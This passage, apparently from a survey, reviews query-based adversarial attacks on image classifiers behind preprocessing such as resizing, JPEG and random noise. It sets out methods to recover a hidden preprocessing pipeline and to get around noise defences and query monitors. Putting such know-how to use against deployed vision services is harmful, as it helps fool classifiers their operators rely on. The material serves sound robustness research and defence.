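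More queries did not close the remaining gap. The researchers gave targeted QEBA between 500 and 50,000 queries per image, well past the point where its distance levelled off. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the unaware attack's distance stayed at 4.5 to 4.8 times that of an attack that knew the preprocessor, at every query budget. With JPEG, the ratio rose from 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000. An attacker with unlimited queries could eventually work out which pixel values have no effect, but a 1024 × 1024 colour image has 3.1 million values, so 50,000 queries allow only one query for every 63 values.

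Real systems chain several preprocessing steps, and their effects on the attack add up. Against a pipeline that resized images from 1024 to 256, cropped them to 224 and compressed them at quality 60, QEBA that did not account for these steps ended with a perturbation of 283.1, or about 41 grey levels per value, which is easy to see. Against the network alone, its perturbation measured 19.1, or about 13 levels per value.

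### Preprocessing as a defence, and how it fell

In 2017, Guo and colleagues tried to use this loss of information as a defence. They argued that a good transformation should be random and have no usable gradient, so that even an attacker who knows about it can't calculate a perturbation that gets past it. Total variance minimisation and image quilting both meet that description. They reported that quilting, with a network retrained on transformed images, withstood 80–90% of attacks in what they called a black-box test.

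The attacker in that test made no queries and computed the images in advance on an ordinary ResNet-50, so the result is about transfer attacks and doesn't show how well the defence would resist an attacker who can query it repeatedly. In a harder test, the attacker had the retrained network and lacked only the transformation. With the better defences, the network then classified up to half of the images correctly, and the paper already judged JPEG and bit-depth reduction weak. Quilting also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the retrained ResNet-50 scored 70% instead of 76%.

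Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, defeated all five transformations with an attacker who knows everything except the random draws. The obstacle is easiest to picture for rounding. A graph of the rounded value against the original is a staircase, flat nearly everywhere, so its gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. Their answer, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real preprocessor going forward but replaces it with something smooth when calculating the gradient. Defences of this kind return nearly the picture they were given, so t(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is to pretend that the preprocessor does nothing:

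$$\nabla_x f(t(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=t(\hat x)}.$$

Here f stands for the classifier's score for a label, and x̂ is the current image. In practice, the attacker:

1. runs x̂ through the preprocessor;
2. calculates the network's gradient at the processed image;
3. changes the unprocessed image x̂ according to that gradient, and repeats.

Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack takes enough steps that the errors matter little. This was enough against JPEG and bit-depth reduction. For the random transformations, Athalye and colleagues also averaged the gradient over many random draws. The strongest defence's accuracy fell to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded, with perturbations of about 1% of the image's own L2 size, the smallest budget in the original paper. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients,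 and the team broke six of those completely and one partially.

### Why a broken defence still hinders queries

BPDA deals with preprocessors that have no useful gradient, such as step functions. Query attackers never calculate a gradient through the preprocessor, so this is not in itself an obstacle for them. Their difficulty is a lack of information, which BPDA avoids only because its attacker can look inside the network. A single gradient calculation gives that attacker an exact number for every value of the processed image. If the system crops the image, the gradient on the border is zero, and the attacker learns at once that changing the border is useless. An attacker who sees only labels has to infer all this from labels that preprocessing has already made less informative.

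The evidence from query attacks mostly fits this account. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attack methods against 16 models and deliberately included defences that others had already broken. On ImageNet, JPEG and bit-depth reduction made the network more accurate than the undefended one against both score-based and decision-based attacks. The gain was slight overall, but sometimes large against query attacks.

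On CIFAR-10, by contrast, JPEG gave almost no protection. With ε = 8/255 and up to 20,000 queries, the JPEG-defended network kept only 2.1% accuracy against two attacks that estimate gradients from random directions, and none against a third score-based attack. The undefended network scored zero against all three. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so 20,000 queries may be enough to overcome the information lost to compression. Compression also reduced accuracy on clean images more, from 92.6% to 80.9% on CIFAR-10 but only from 78.0% to 77.3% on ImageNet. A classifier that is less accurate on compressed images probably has many of them close to a decision boundary.

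### When preprocessing helps the attacker

*Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (April 2026) argues that attacks work better when applied after compression because compressing an image brings it closer to the boundaries of other classes, so a smaller perturbation changes the label. The researchers sampled small neighbourhoods around 100 correctly classified images. The share of each neighbourhood with the correct label shrank as the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10. The networks had not been retrained on compressed images, which may have made the effect larger.

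Unlike in the attacks above, the attacker in this paper has the network's gradients and adds the perturbation δ after preprocessing. The network receives t(x) + δ rather than t(x + δ), so the preprocessor cannot erase any of δ. An outsider who uploads a picture to a service that then compresses it does not have the gradients and can only add δ before the compression.

Compression helped the defender when it came after the attack. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a one-step gradient attack left ResNet-18 with 23.4% accuracy. Compressing the attacked images raised this to 45.9%, while compressing the images before the attack left accuracy at 8.5%.

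It is hard to tell how much of that last drop comes from compression. The paper's text gives 23.4% for the plain attack, but its main results table gives 10.0% at the same stated budget, which would shrink the advantage from 15 percentage points to less than two. A separate comparison at matched budgets puts the advantage at 3.9 points for ε = 0.02 and 0.7 points for ε = 0.08. For a stronger attack with repeated steps, compressing first made the attack less effective in the main CIFAR-100 results, where ResNet-18 kept 4.7% accuracy with compression and 0.01% without it. Compression may well help the attack, but these results don't show a large effect.

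Resizing can help an attacker much more dramatically. If the software keeps one pixel in 21, an attacker who knows which pixels are kept can write a different picture into them while leaving the large image looking almost unchanged. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) attributes these image-scaling attacks to scaling algorithms not treating all pixels equally. Attacks that don't account for the resize waste so much effort for the same reason. Because the shrunken image shows the target class, even a network immune to adversarial examples would mislabel the original. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) combines this weakness with a decision-based attack on the network behind the resize, and finds most existing defences against scaling attacks ineffective.

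The amplifier idea also gets some support from an attack that uses only the model's labels and whose perturbation does go through the compressor. When Sitawarin and colleagues built knowledge of the JPEG step at quality 60 into HopSkipJump, its average distance fell from 9.2 to 1.5, less than half the 3.6 measured without compression.

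## How can an attack work through preprocessing it cannot see?

An attacker who faces an unknown preprocessor has to identify it and then use that knowledge in the attack. The second step is easier to explain first, so suppose the attacker already has an exact copy of the preprocessor to run locally but still has to query the target model for labels.

### Searching at the network's own size

Resizing does nothing to an image that is already the right size. If a system shrinks every picture to 224 × 224, the attacker can submit 224 × 224 pictures that reach the network unchanged. The bypassing attack by Sitawarin and colleagues uses this by shrinking the original photograph, then running HopSkipJump or any other query attack on the small version to produce a small adversarial image. If the system resizes to 256 and then crops to 224, the attacker submits 256-pixel images and changes only the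 middle.

The attacker then needs a full-size picture that shrinks to exactly that small image and differs as little as possible from the original photograph. For a crop, this means pasting the small image back inside the original border. For a resize, it takes some linear algebra but no queries. Every pixel of the small image is a weighted average of original pixels, so the resize is a matrix M with one row of weights per small pixel. If x is the original and x_s the small adversarial image, the smallest full-size perturbation is

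$$\delta^*=M^{+}(x_s-Mx),\qquad M^{+}=M^{\top}(MM^{\top})^{-1}.$$

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. Many changes to the full-size image produce the same small image, and the pseudo-inverse gives the change with the smallest L2 norm.

Suppose a resize averages four pixels, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, into one pixel of 0.5, and the attack on the small image finds that the label changes at 0.6. Here M = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so MMᵀ = ¼ and M⁺ is a column of four ones. The formula adds 0.1 to every original pixel, for an L2 size of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Adding 0.4 to a single pixel would also raise the average to 0.6, but with twice the L2 size. If the resize instead kept only the first pixel, M would be (1, 0, 0, 0), and raising the small pixel by 0.1 would change only that first pixel, for an L2 size of 0.1.

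In general, changing one pixel of the resized image by Δ takes a full-size perturbation of size |Δ|/‖w‖, where w is that pixel's row of resizing weights (as long as no two resized pixels share an original one). With nearest-neighbour resizing, ‖w‖ is 1, so the full-size perturbation is no larger than the small one. With bilinear resizing from 1024 to 224, it is on average about 1.57 times as large. Applying this factor to the results on the bare network gives sizes close to those measured. For untargeted HopSkipJump, 3.6 on the bare network gives a predicted size of 5.7, and the measured size was 6.0. For targeted HopSkipJump, 32.2 gives 50.7, and the measured size was 50.3. For QEBA, 19.1 gives 30.1, and the measured size was 30.0. So the bypassing attack removes nearly all of the unnecessary perturbation, and the remaining increase over the bare network comes from the averaging in the resize.

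Bypassing can also make an attack worse. With bilinear resizing from 256 to 224, the bypassing version of HopSkipJump ended at 6.1 and the unaware version at 5.1. Neighbouring pixels in the small image now share original pixels, so some fine patterns in the small image require large changes in the full-size one, and a search that measures only the small image doesn't account for them. The paper's own results contradict its claim that bypassing is preferable at every image size tested.

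### Scaling-aware noise

Gao and colleagues had already used knowledge of the resize in a query attack. Their technique, scaling-aware noise sampling (SNS), still searches in the full-size image but changes the random noise that HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT adds to it. The attacker draws noise u at the network's input size and looks for full-size noise that shrinks to u. Solving that exactly for every query would be slow, so SNS takes a single gradient step toward the solution. If the resize is linear and the step starts from zero noise, the step is proportional to Mᵀu, which spreads each small noise value over the original pixels that feed it. On 50 face photographs, the single step did almost as well as the exact solution, ending at 1.72 compared with 1.68.

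Gao and colleagues tested SNS on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 × 672 pixels, which the system shrank to 224 × 224 for a ResNet-50. After 10,000 queries, the median distance was 1.42 without SNS and 0.45 with it. HopSkipJump applied directly to the 224-pixel image reached 1.78.

These figures need careful interpretation because the paper divides each perturbation's L2 size by the scaling ratio, here 3. On face photographs, the scaled distance fell from 5.26 at 224 pixels to 1.73 at 672 and 1.03 at 1120. Undoing the division gives 5.3, 5.2 and 5.2. The perturbation was about the same size in all three cases, but most pixels in the larger images were unchanged. The image sizes also favour the attacker, because when the ratio is exactly 3 or 5, OpenCV's linear resizing, which the experiment used, samples only the centre pixel of each block, as nearest-neighbour resizing does.

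Knowing the resize also helped against a live commercial image-analysis service, raising the success rate at a scaled distance of 2 from 21.8% for the small-image attack to 51.7%. The test used 100 photographs with 3,000 queries each, at a cost of about $1.18 per photograph.

### When the preprocessor has no way around it

For rounding and JPEG, which an attacker can't avoid by submitting a smaller picture, Sitawarin and colleagues propose the biased-gradient attack. It modifies attacks that estimate a gradient from random noise. The attacker passes each noisy image through their own copy of the preprocessor before submitting it. This removes noise that the preprocessor would erase, so the attacker doesn't use queries to test it and averages over changes that reach the network.

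The average estimates the gradient at the processed image. To turn it into a direction for the original image, the attacker uses the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x S(t(x))=J_t(x)^{\top}\,\nabla S\big|_{t(x)}.$$

S is the score the attacker wants to lower, and J_t lists how strongly each processed value responds to each original one. Pixels that a crop removes have zeros in J_t, so the attack doesn't change them. In the four-pixel example, the attack changes all four pixels by the same amount. The attacker replaces rounding with a smooth approximation, much as in BPDA.

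Recovery also changes, because JPEG has no pseudo-inverse. The attacker looks for a full-size image z that minimises

$$\|z-x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\|t(z)-x_s\|_2^2.$$

The first term keeps z close to the original, and the second moves its processed version toward x_s, the adversarial image that the search found. A larger λ gives the second term more weight. The attacker tries ten values of λ by binary search, using one query per value to check the label, and keeps the smallest that still produces a wrong label. Because the processed image doesn't have to match x_s exactly, the attacker can shrink the perturbation further.

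### How much the knowledge is worth

Each distance in the table is the average adversarial distance for untargeted HopSkipJump under the best of several attack settings. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the neural compressor on 256 × 256 images and the denoiser on 128 × 128 images, so distances for those two can be safely compared only within a row.

| Preprocessor | Unaware | SNS | Bypassing | Biased-gradient |
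|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Quantisation, 4 bits | 9.7 | 6.4 | – | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 2.7 | – | 1.5 |
| Neural compression | 25.1 | 17.6 | – | 15.8 |
| Neural denoiser | 24.4 | 55.0 | – | 10.5 |

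SNS does about as well as the two newer attacks against cropping and resizing, but they do better against rounding and JPEG, and in targeted attacks. With nearest-neighbour resizing, targeted HopSkipJump ended at 153.4 when unaware of the preprocessing, 112.6 with SNS and 33.3 with bypassing. This is probably because SNS improves the noise but has no recovery step to remove what remains of the starting photograph from the pixels that the resize ignores.

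Neural compression leaves a much larger gap. Compressing an already compressed picture changes it again, so the probe that reaches the network isn't quite the one the attacker sent. Targeted QEBA gained almost nothing against the compressor in the table (78.6 unaware, 75.8 with biased gradients). For another compressor, the paper gives two conflicting sets of untargeted results. In one, the biased-gradient attack beats SNS (12.6 versus 14.3), and in the other the two figures are swapped. Both attacks clearly beat the unaware one in either set, but it is uncertain which of the two is better.

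The benefit also depends heavily on tuning. Against JPEG at quality 60, the biased-gradient version of HopSkipJump ended at a distance of 22.2 with its default step size, while the unaware attack reached 9.2 after tuning. With 4-bit quantisation the figures were 19.2 and 9.7. An attacker who tuned without knowing the preprocessor therefore did better than one who knew the preprocessor but didn't tune. Combining that knowledge with tuning reduced the distance to 1.5 for JPEG and 3.1 for quantisation. The budget of 5,000 queries per image doesn't count the runs with worse settings, so a real attacker would need somewhat more queries than the table suggests.

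The gains also appear on models other than ResNet-18. With biased gradients, the targeted QEBA result fell from 134.2 to 32.3 on an EfficientNet behind a nearest-neighbour resize, and from 95.9 to 48.1 on a vision transformer behind JPEG.

### Why JPEG ends below the bare network

An attacker who knows about a crop or a nearest-neighbour resize can at best match the distance of 3.6 that HopSkipJump reaches with no preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues report a much smaller distance for JPEG but do not explain it.

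Rounding is probably a large part of the reason. With 4-bit quantisation, a pixel value of 93 rounds to 85 and 94 rounds to 102, so raising the pixel by one grey level moves the network's input by 17. An unaware attacker can't tell which values are next to such a threshold, but one with a copy of the preprocessor can, and the recovery step favours these small changes. The same applies to JPEG's rounding, which has larger steps at lower quality. The biased-gradient distances fit this, falling from 2.8 at quality 100 to 2.3 at quality 80 and 1.5 at quality 60. The 3.1 for 4-bit quantisation is also below 3.6, while 6-bit and 8-bit quantisation, which have finer steps, both gave 3.9.

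The same trend would appear if compression moved images closer to the boundaries between classes, as the paper on compression as an amplifier argues, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations. The network may also have mislabelled some images after compression alone, and these would count as distances near zero. But this can't account for much of the trend, because nearly 60% of the images would have to be mislabelled, and Dong and colleagues found that JPEG lowered their ImageNet classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

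JPEG doesn't help every attack. Targeted QEBA with biased gradients ended at 21.0, slightly worse than its 19.1 on the network without preprocessing.

### Finding the preprocessor by guess and check

All this assumes the attacker knows the preprocessor. Gao and colleagues relied on an earlier technique that tries a scaling attack for each combination of resizing method and input size in turn until one works, which takes hundreds of label-only queries. Sitawarin and colleagues found a test that needs fewer queries and also covers cropping and compression.

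The attacker first builds an unstable pair, two almost identical images that the system labels differently. The attacker starts with any two images that have different labels, such as a cat and a dog, and submits a mixture that takes each pixel at random from one or the other. If the system answers "cat", the mixture replaces the cat image, and if it answers "dog", the mixture replaces the dog image. Each round removes about half of the differences. Once the images differ in only one place, the attacker repeatedly halves that difference until it is one grey level. This takes about 40 queries. The two images are now so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any further change that reaches the network will push both to the same side.

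The attacker next guesses the preprocessor, such as "a central crop to 224 pixels". On their own computer, they alter both images in ways that this preprocessor would erase. For a crop, they change the border. For other preprocessors, a simple program raises or lowers random pixels by one level and keeps the changes that leave the processed image exactly the same, until they add up to a large change.

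The attacker then submits the two altered images. If the guess is right, the network receives the same inputs as before and still returns two different labels. If the guess is wrong, the alterations probably reach the network and the labels probably agree. A wrong guess can pass by luck, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations until the chance of a wrong guess passing every round is below 1%. If a wrong guess passes half the time, seven rounds are enough, since (½)⁷ is about 0.8%.

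Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on image classifiers that the public can query on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each experiment, they picked ten ImageNet models at random and checked the answers against the models' published settings.

| What the attacker has to determine | Queries (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Resize, from a list of typical ones | 48.7 ± 6.8 |
| Central crop of any size | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
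| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resize to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |

About 40 queries in each row go into building the pair, so recognising a typical resize takes only about nine more. "Typical" means that at least two models use it, and the list holds seven sizes with two interpolation methods. Finding the crop size takes few queries because each test shows whether the real crop is larger or smaller than the guess, which lets the attacker halve the remaining range. If the guess is larger than the real crop, the altered border lies entirely in the part that the system discards, and the labels stay different. For an arbitrary resize, the attacker has to try the sizes one by one. The standard deviation is huge because the number of queries depends on how far down the list the right size is.

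Even 632 queries is a small number compared with the 5,000 that the attacks in the previous table used on every image. The attacker makes these queries once and can reuse the result until the operator changes the system.

### Where guessing fails

The experiments don't show that an attacker can discover every pipeline. Ten models per experiment is a small sample, and developers who publish their settings probably tend to use standard ones. The distances in the attack results also come from a local network whose preprocessor the researchers chose.

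The most obvious limit is that the real preprocessor may not be on the attacker's list of guesses. The attacker may then reject every candidate, or accept one that is merely close. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) points out that software libraries implement the same resizing method differently, for instance in how they smooth the image beforehand, so a list of method names and sizes may not be enough. Each library the attacker has to consider multiplies the number of candidates.

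Another limit is that some of these methods assume the preprocessor is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Cropping, resizing to a fixed size and rounding are idempotent, and JPEG nearly is. Blurring isn't, because a second blur softens the picture further, and neither are neural compressors. The biased-gradient attack assumes idempotence when it sends images that have already gone through the preprocessor. So does a simpler version of guess and check, in which the attacker runs an image through the guessed preprocessor and checks whether the label stays the same. The border-changing version needs only two different images with the same processed result. Biased gradients can still help without idempotence, as the neural denoiser results in the table show.

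Query attacks also usually treat pixel values as continuous, but real image files store them as whole numbers. The pseudo-inverse may give a change of 1.3 grey levels when a file can store only a change of 1 or 2. This is why the unstable pair needs two rounds of halving instead of the one a continuous image would need.

A chain of preprocessors is easier to identify than to attack through. The attacker can identify one step at a time, starting with the first and treating everything after it as part of the classifier. The query counts for each step should therefore roughly add up rather than multiply. Based on the figures above, identifying an unknown resize, crop and JPEG quality would take about 750 queries in total. The attacker also doesn't need to know whether resizing or cropping comes first, because swapping them has almost no effect if their sizes are adjusted to match.

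Attacking through the chain is another matter. The results below are for targeted QEBA.

| Chain | Unaware | SNS | Biased-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, round to 8 bits | 122.4 | 144.9 | 97.9 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG at quality 60 | 283.1 | 237.5 | 153.7 |
| Resize 512 to 224, round to 6 bits | 89.8 | 90.9 | 49.0 |

The first chain is close to what happens to an ordinary upload, and full knowledge of it reduced the distance by only a fifth. With a nearest-neighbour resize alone, the same attack's distance had fallen from 90.5 to 19.4. In the second chain, the aware attacker still changed the average pixel by about 22 grey levels, which is plainly visible. A careful attacker might do better by submitting smaller images to avoid the resize and crop, and using biased gradients only for the rounding. But the sixfold improvement for JPEG alone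 is a poor predictor of the improvement for a whole pipeline.

Guess and check also requires querying the target. An attacker who can't do that can instead design one perturbation to work with several plausible preprocessors. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, where the system first finds and crops the face. They gave the attacker the right recognition network and varied only the preprocessing. With one mismatched pair of face detectors, the success rate dropped from 100% to 22%, while the interpolation method made little difference. Optimising over five detectors' crops and four resizing methods at once improved success by up to 27%, but an attacker who could identify the detector would still do better.

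### Keeping the pipeline secret

Keeping its preprocessing secret gives a company some protection, since attackers who don't find out what it is get much worse results. But attackers have few possible settings to search through. There are about 1,200 combinations of 601 sizes and two interpolation methods, and 51 JPEG quality values from 50 to 100. An unusual preprocessor that attackers don't think to test would be harder to identify, though it may also lower accuracy on ordinary pictures.

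*Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) recovers undocumented preprocessing from commercial vision-language models. This extends the same kind of extraction to systems that answer questions about pictures in words instead of returning class labels. The models cut each picture into square patches. When they were asked to count the cells in a coloured grid, their accuracy collapsed at regular intervals, whenever the cell edges fell exactly between patches. The spacing of these collapses narrowed down the patch size and the internal image size. To choose among the remaining candidates, the researchers shrank test pictures to each candidate size beforehand and compared the answers with those for the original pictures. Resizing is idempotent, so the model's own resize leaves a picture already at the right size unchanged, and the answers for that size should match the originals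 most often.

This took far more queries than the tests on classifiers. Hu and colleagues used 200 pictures for every cell size and repeated the experiment six times, partly because the commercial models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Their method also assumes that the system doesn't crop the picture. But it doesn't need scores or fixed labels, and they report that the recovered settings improved transfer attacks. Vague or variable answers may therefore not be enough to hide a service's pipeline.

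Monitoring queries looks more promising than hiding the preprocessing settings. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* compares each query with earlier ones. On average, it flags attacks after 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, the latter slightly fewer than an attacker needs to identify a typical resize. The tests covered HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack, SimBA and Square Attack but not preprocessor extraction, whose first queries mix two different photographs and may look less suspicious. Even if the detector missed the extraction, the attack that follows would still need hundreds or thousands of similar queries. But honest users also send similar pictures, and an earlier detector, Blacklight, raised most of its false alarms on series of stills from the same camera.

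A defender can also choose a preprocessor that an attacker gains little from knowing. Gao and colleagues recommend resizing methods that weight all pixels equally, such as area averaging. In the four-pixel example, this weighting forced the attacker to change every pixel by the full 0.1. For a resize from 1024 to 224, the smallest full-size perturbation would be about 4.57 times the small one, or 16.5 for untargeted HopSkipJump, which is what an unaware attacker gets with nearest-neighbour resizing. The network is as easy to fool as before, but the attacker can no longer confine the change to a few pixels among many clean ones. However, common machine-learning software uses other resizing methods by default, and switching can reduce accuracy or require the developer to retrain the network.

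Filters added in front of a weak resize did less well. One of them applies a median filter to the pixels the resize relies on, which stalls an ordinary attack. If the neighbourhood holds the values 1, 2 and 3, raising the 2 to 3 raises the median to 3, but raising it further has no effect. Gao and colleagues got around this by calculating the gradient as if the filter took a weighted average of the middle values, which spreads the change over several pixels. The attack's scaled distance after 10,000 queries fell from 6.01 to 1.24, below the 1.78 of the attack on the small image. They got around four of the five defences they tested, all but a filter that replaces each pixel the resize relies on with a randomly chosen neighbour.

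## What changes when the preprocessing is random?

Gao and colleagues failed to get around only one filter, which picks its pixels at random. Even an attacker who knows exactly how a random preprocessor works can't predict what it will do to the next image. Randomness also makes the guess-and-check test unreliable, because the label of an image close to the decision boundary can change by chance.

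The simplest random preprocessor adds noise to every pixel value. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed this to counter query attacks and called it Small Noise Defense. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea under the name Random Noise Defense. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation ν of typically 0.01 or 0.02, about 2.5 or 5 grey levels.

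### Why a little noise does so much damage

A query attack compares the model's answers for two nearby images. Byun and colleagues use a function of one number to show how random preprocessing disrupts this comparison. The attacker wants to compare the function's values at 1.000 and 1.001, but the defence adds 0.08 to the first input and −0.03 to the second, so the attacker receives the values at 1.080 and 0.971. These inputs are 109 times as far apart as the attacker intended, and in the opposite order.

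On CIFAR-10 images, noise of 0.01 made the margin between the correct label's confidence and the next highest vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The difference between two noisy measurements of this margin has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. If the errors are normally distributed, a change to the image that lowers the true margin by 0.01 will appear to raise it 43% of the time.

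The same noise affects ordinary users much less than attackers. It changed the label of 2.1% of clean test images, but of about 25% of the images that label-only attacks submitted, because those images lie near the model's decision boundary.

Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on 250 ImageNet images, with an L2 limit of 5 and 20,000 queries per image. Noise of 0.01 lowered the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. Even noise of 0.001, a quarter of a grey level, lowered it to 29.5%.

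### The ratio of the two noises

Qin and colleagues write the attacker's gradient estimate under this defence as

$$g_{\mu,\nu}(x)=\frac{L(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-L(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u.$$

As before, L is the number the attacker wants to lower, and u is the attacker's random noise image. μ is the attacker's step size, and v₁ and v₂ are the noise images the defence draws for the two queries.

If L is nearly linear over such short distances, the top of the fraction is μ times the slope along u, plus ν times the slope along v₁ − v₂. Only the first part is useful, and the second is typically √2·ν/μ times as large. The ratio ν/μ therefore matters more than the size of the noise itself. With N comparisons in d dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient falls from about N/d to about

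$$\frac{N}{d\,\bigl(1+2(\nu/\mu)^2\bigr)}.$$

An equally good estimate takes three times as many comparisons when ν = μ, and 801 times as many when ν is 20 times μ. Qin and colleagues prove a related upper bound on the number of queries, which grows with (ν/μ + √2/2)². An upper bound can't prove that an attack has to be slow. Their experiments give better support, since the attacks generally failed more often as ν/μ grew.

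### Asking again, or taking larger steps

The attacker can submit each image M times and average the answers. This is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues applied to gradients to break the random defences of 2017. Averaging M independent answers divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M. In the example above, ten repeats reduce the share of wrong comparisons from 43% to 29%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 87. With 10,000 queries, an attack that uses one query per step can take 10,000 steps without repeats, 1,000 with M = 10, and about 115 with M = 87.

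An attack that estimates gradients does better to try new directions than to repeat queries. With N comparisons in total and M per direction, the attacker can try only N/M directions, and the squared cosine becomes N/(d(M + 2(ν/μ)²)), which is largest at M = 1. New directions average out the defence's noise as well as repeats do, and also provide new information about the gradient.

Square Attack stands to gain more from repeating queries, because it keeps or rejects each change after one comparison, and a wrong decision stays in the image. It also needs so few queries on an undefended network that repeating them is practical.

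Qin and colleagues tested EOT with ν = 0.02 and an L∞ limit of 0.05. The table gives the share of images on which the attack failed. The NES attack estimates gradients from random directions.

| Attack and data | Query budget | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 48.4% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 × M | 48.4% | 36.1% | 34.2% |
| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
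| NES, ImageNet | 10,000 × M | 76.2% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square, ImageNet | 10,000 | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |

The attacker can also reduce the ratio by increasing μ, which requires no extra queries. With ν and μ both at 0.01, NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images. But L is curved, so the difference in its value between two distant points gives a poor estimate of its slope at x. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% for NES and from 5.0% to 25.7% for Bandits.

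The NES rows in the table use μ = 0.001, a twentieth of the defence's noise, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. When Qin and colleagues tuned both μ and M, NES failed on only 5.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 24.5% of ImageNet images, though not necessarily on the same networks. Square Attack failed on 11.6% and 10.1%, respectively. A suitable step size μ probably helped NES far more than averaging did.

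### Noisy labels

An attacker who sees only labels can repeat each query and take a majority vote. Byun and colleagues tried this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with random noise of 0.01 as the defence and an L2 limit of 1. Within 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images without the defence and 22.7% with it, using single queries. Voting over five queries lowered the success rate to 18.2% because it left too few steps for the attack. Voting helped only with much larger budgets. At 200,000 queries, the success rate was 31.0% with single queries and 46.6% with votes over 20.

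Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging can't recover the network's true output, because the network isn't linear. Their example is F(x) = xᵀx, whose average under noise is too high by dν², or about 15 for a 224 × 224 colour image at ν = 0.01. But this error is the same at every x, so it cancels when an attacker compares two images. The attacker also has to fool the system while the noise is present, so the averaged output is the right target.

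*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) uses the repeated queries more carefully. HopSkipJump finds the boundary by repeatedly halving a line, and one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, randomly changing 5% of the labels increased HopSkipJump's median perturbation (L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels) from 0.006 to 0.022. Voting over three queries reduced it to 0.007, and PopSkipJump reached 0.006 with less than half as many queries as voting.

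PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line. After each answer, the attacker updates an estimate of where the curve crosses the boundary, how steep it is and how noisy the labels are, then queries the point that should be most informative. The attacker also uses this estimate to calculate how many noise images will make the next gradient estimate as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be if the labels weren't noisy. The noise in these images is much stronger than in HopSkipJump's, which has the same benefit as raising μ.

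Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against added noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The final perturbation stayed about the same size at every noise level, and they concluded that these defences add almost no robustness. However, an attack at high noise could take a million queries, which is compatible with the results of Byun and colleagues, whose main tests stopped at 20,000. Random noise mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs, so how much it protects a system depends on how many queries the operator allows. In an earlier MNIST test, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) needed 10,000 to 50,000 queries to match a white-box attack on a classifier with random inputs.

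### Noise inside the network

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to the network's intermediate results, or features, instead of to the image. They show that the chance of a wrong decision depends on the ratio of the defence's noise to the attacker's, and on how sensitive L is to the features compared with the pixels. A defender can therefore choose layers where noise disrupts an attack but rarely changes the label of a clean image. In their measurements, this relative sensitivity increased as an image moved toward a wrong label, so the defence should get stronger during an attack.

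They compared noise in the two places at levels that lowered accuracy on clean images by similar amounts. The next table gives robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the attack, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy on clean images was about 95% with noise in either place.

| Attack, place of the noise | M = 1, 1,000 queries | M = 5, 1,000 queries | M = 5, 5,000 queries | M = 10, 1,000 queries | M = 10, 10,000 queries |
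|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, image | 52.9% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 35.0% | 13.3% |
| Square, features | 54.5% | 45.1% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 21.1% |
| NES, image | 92.4% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| NES, features | 91.8% | 93.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

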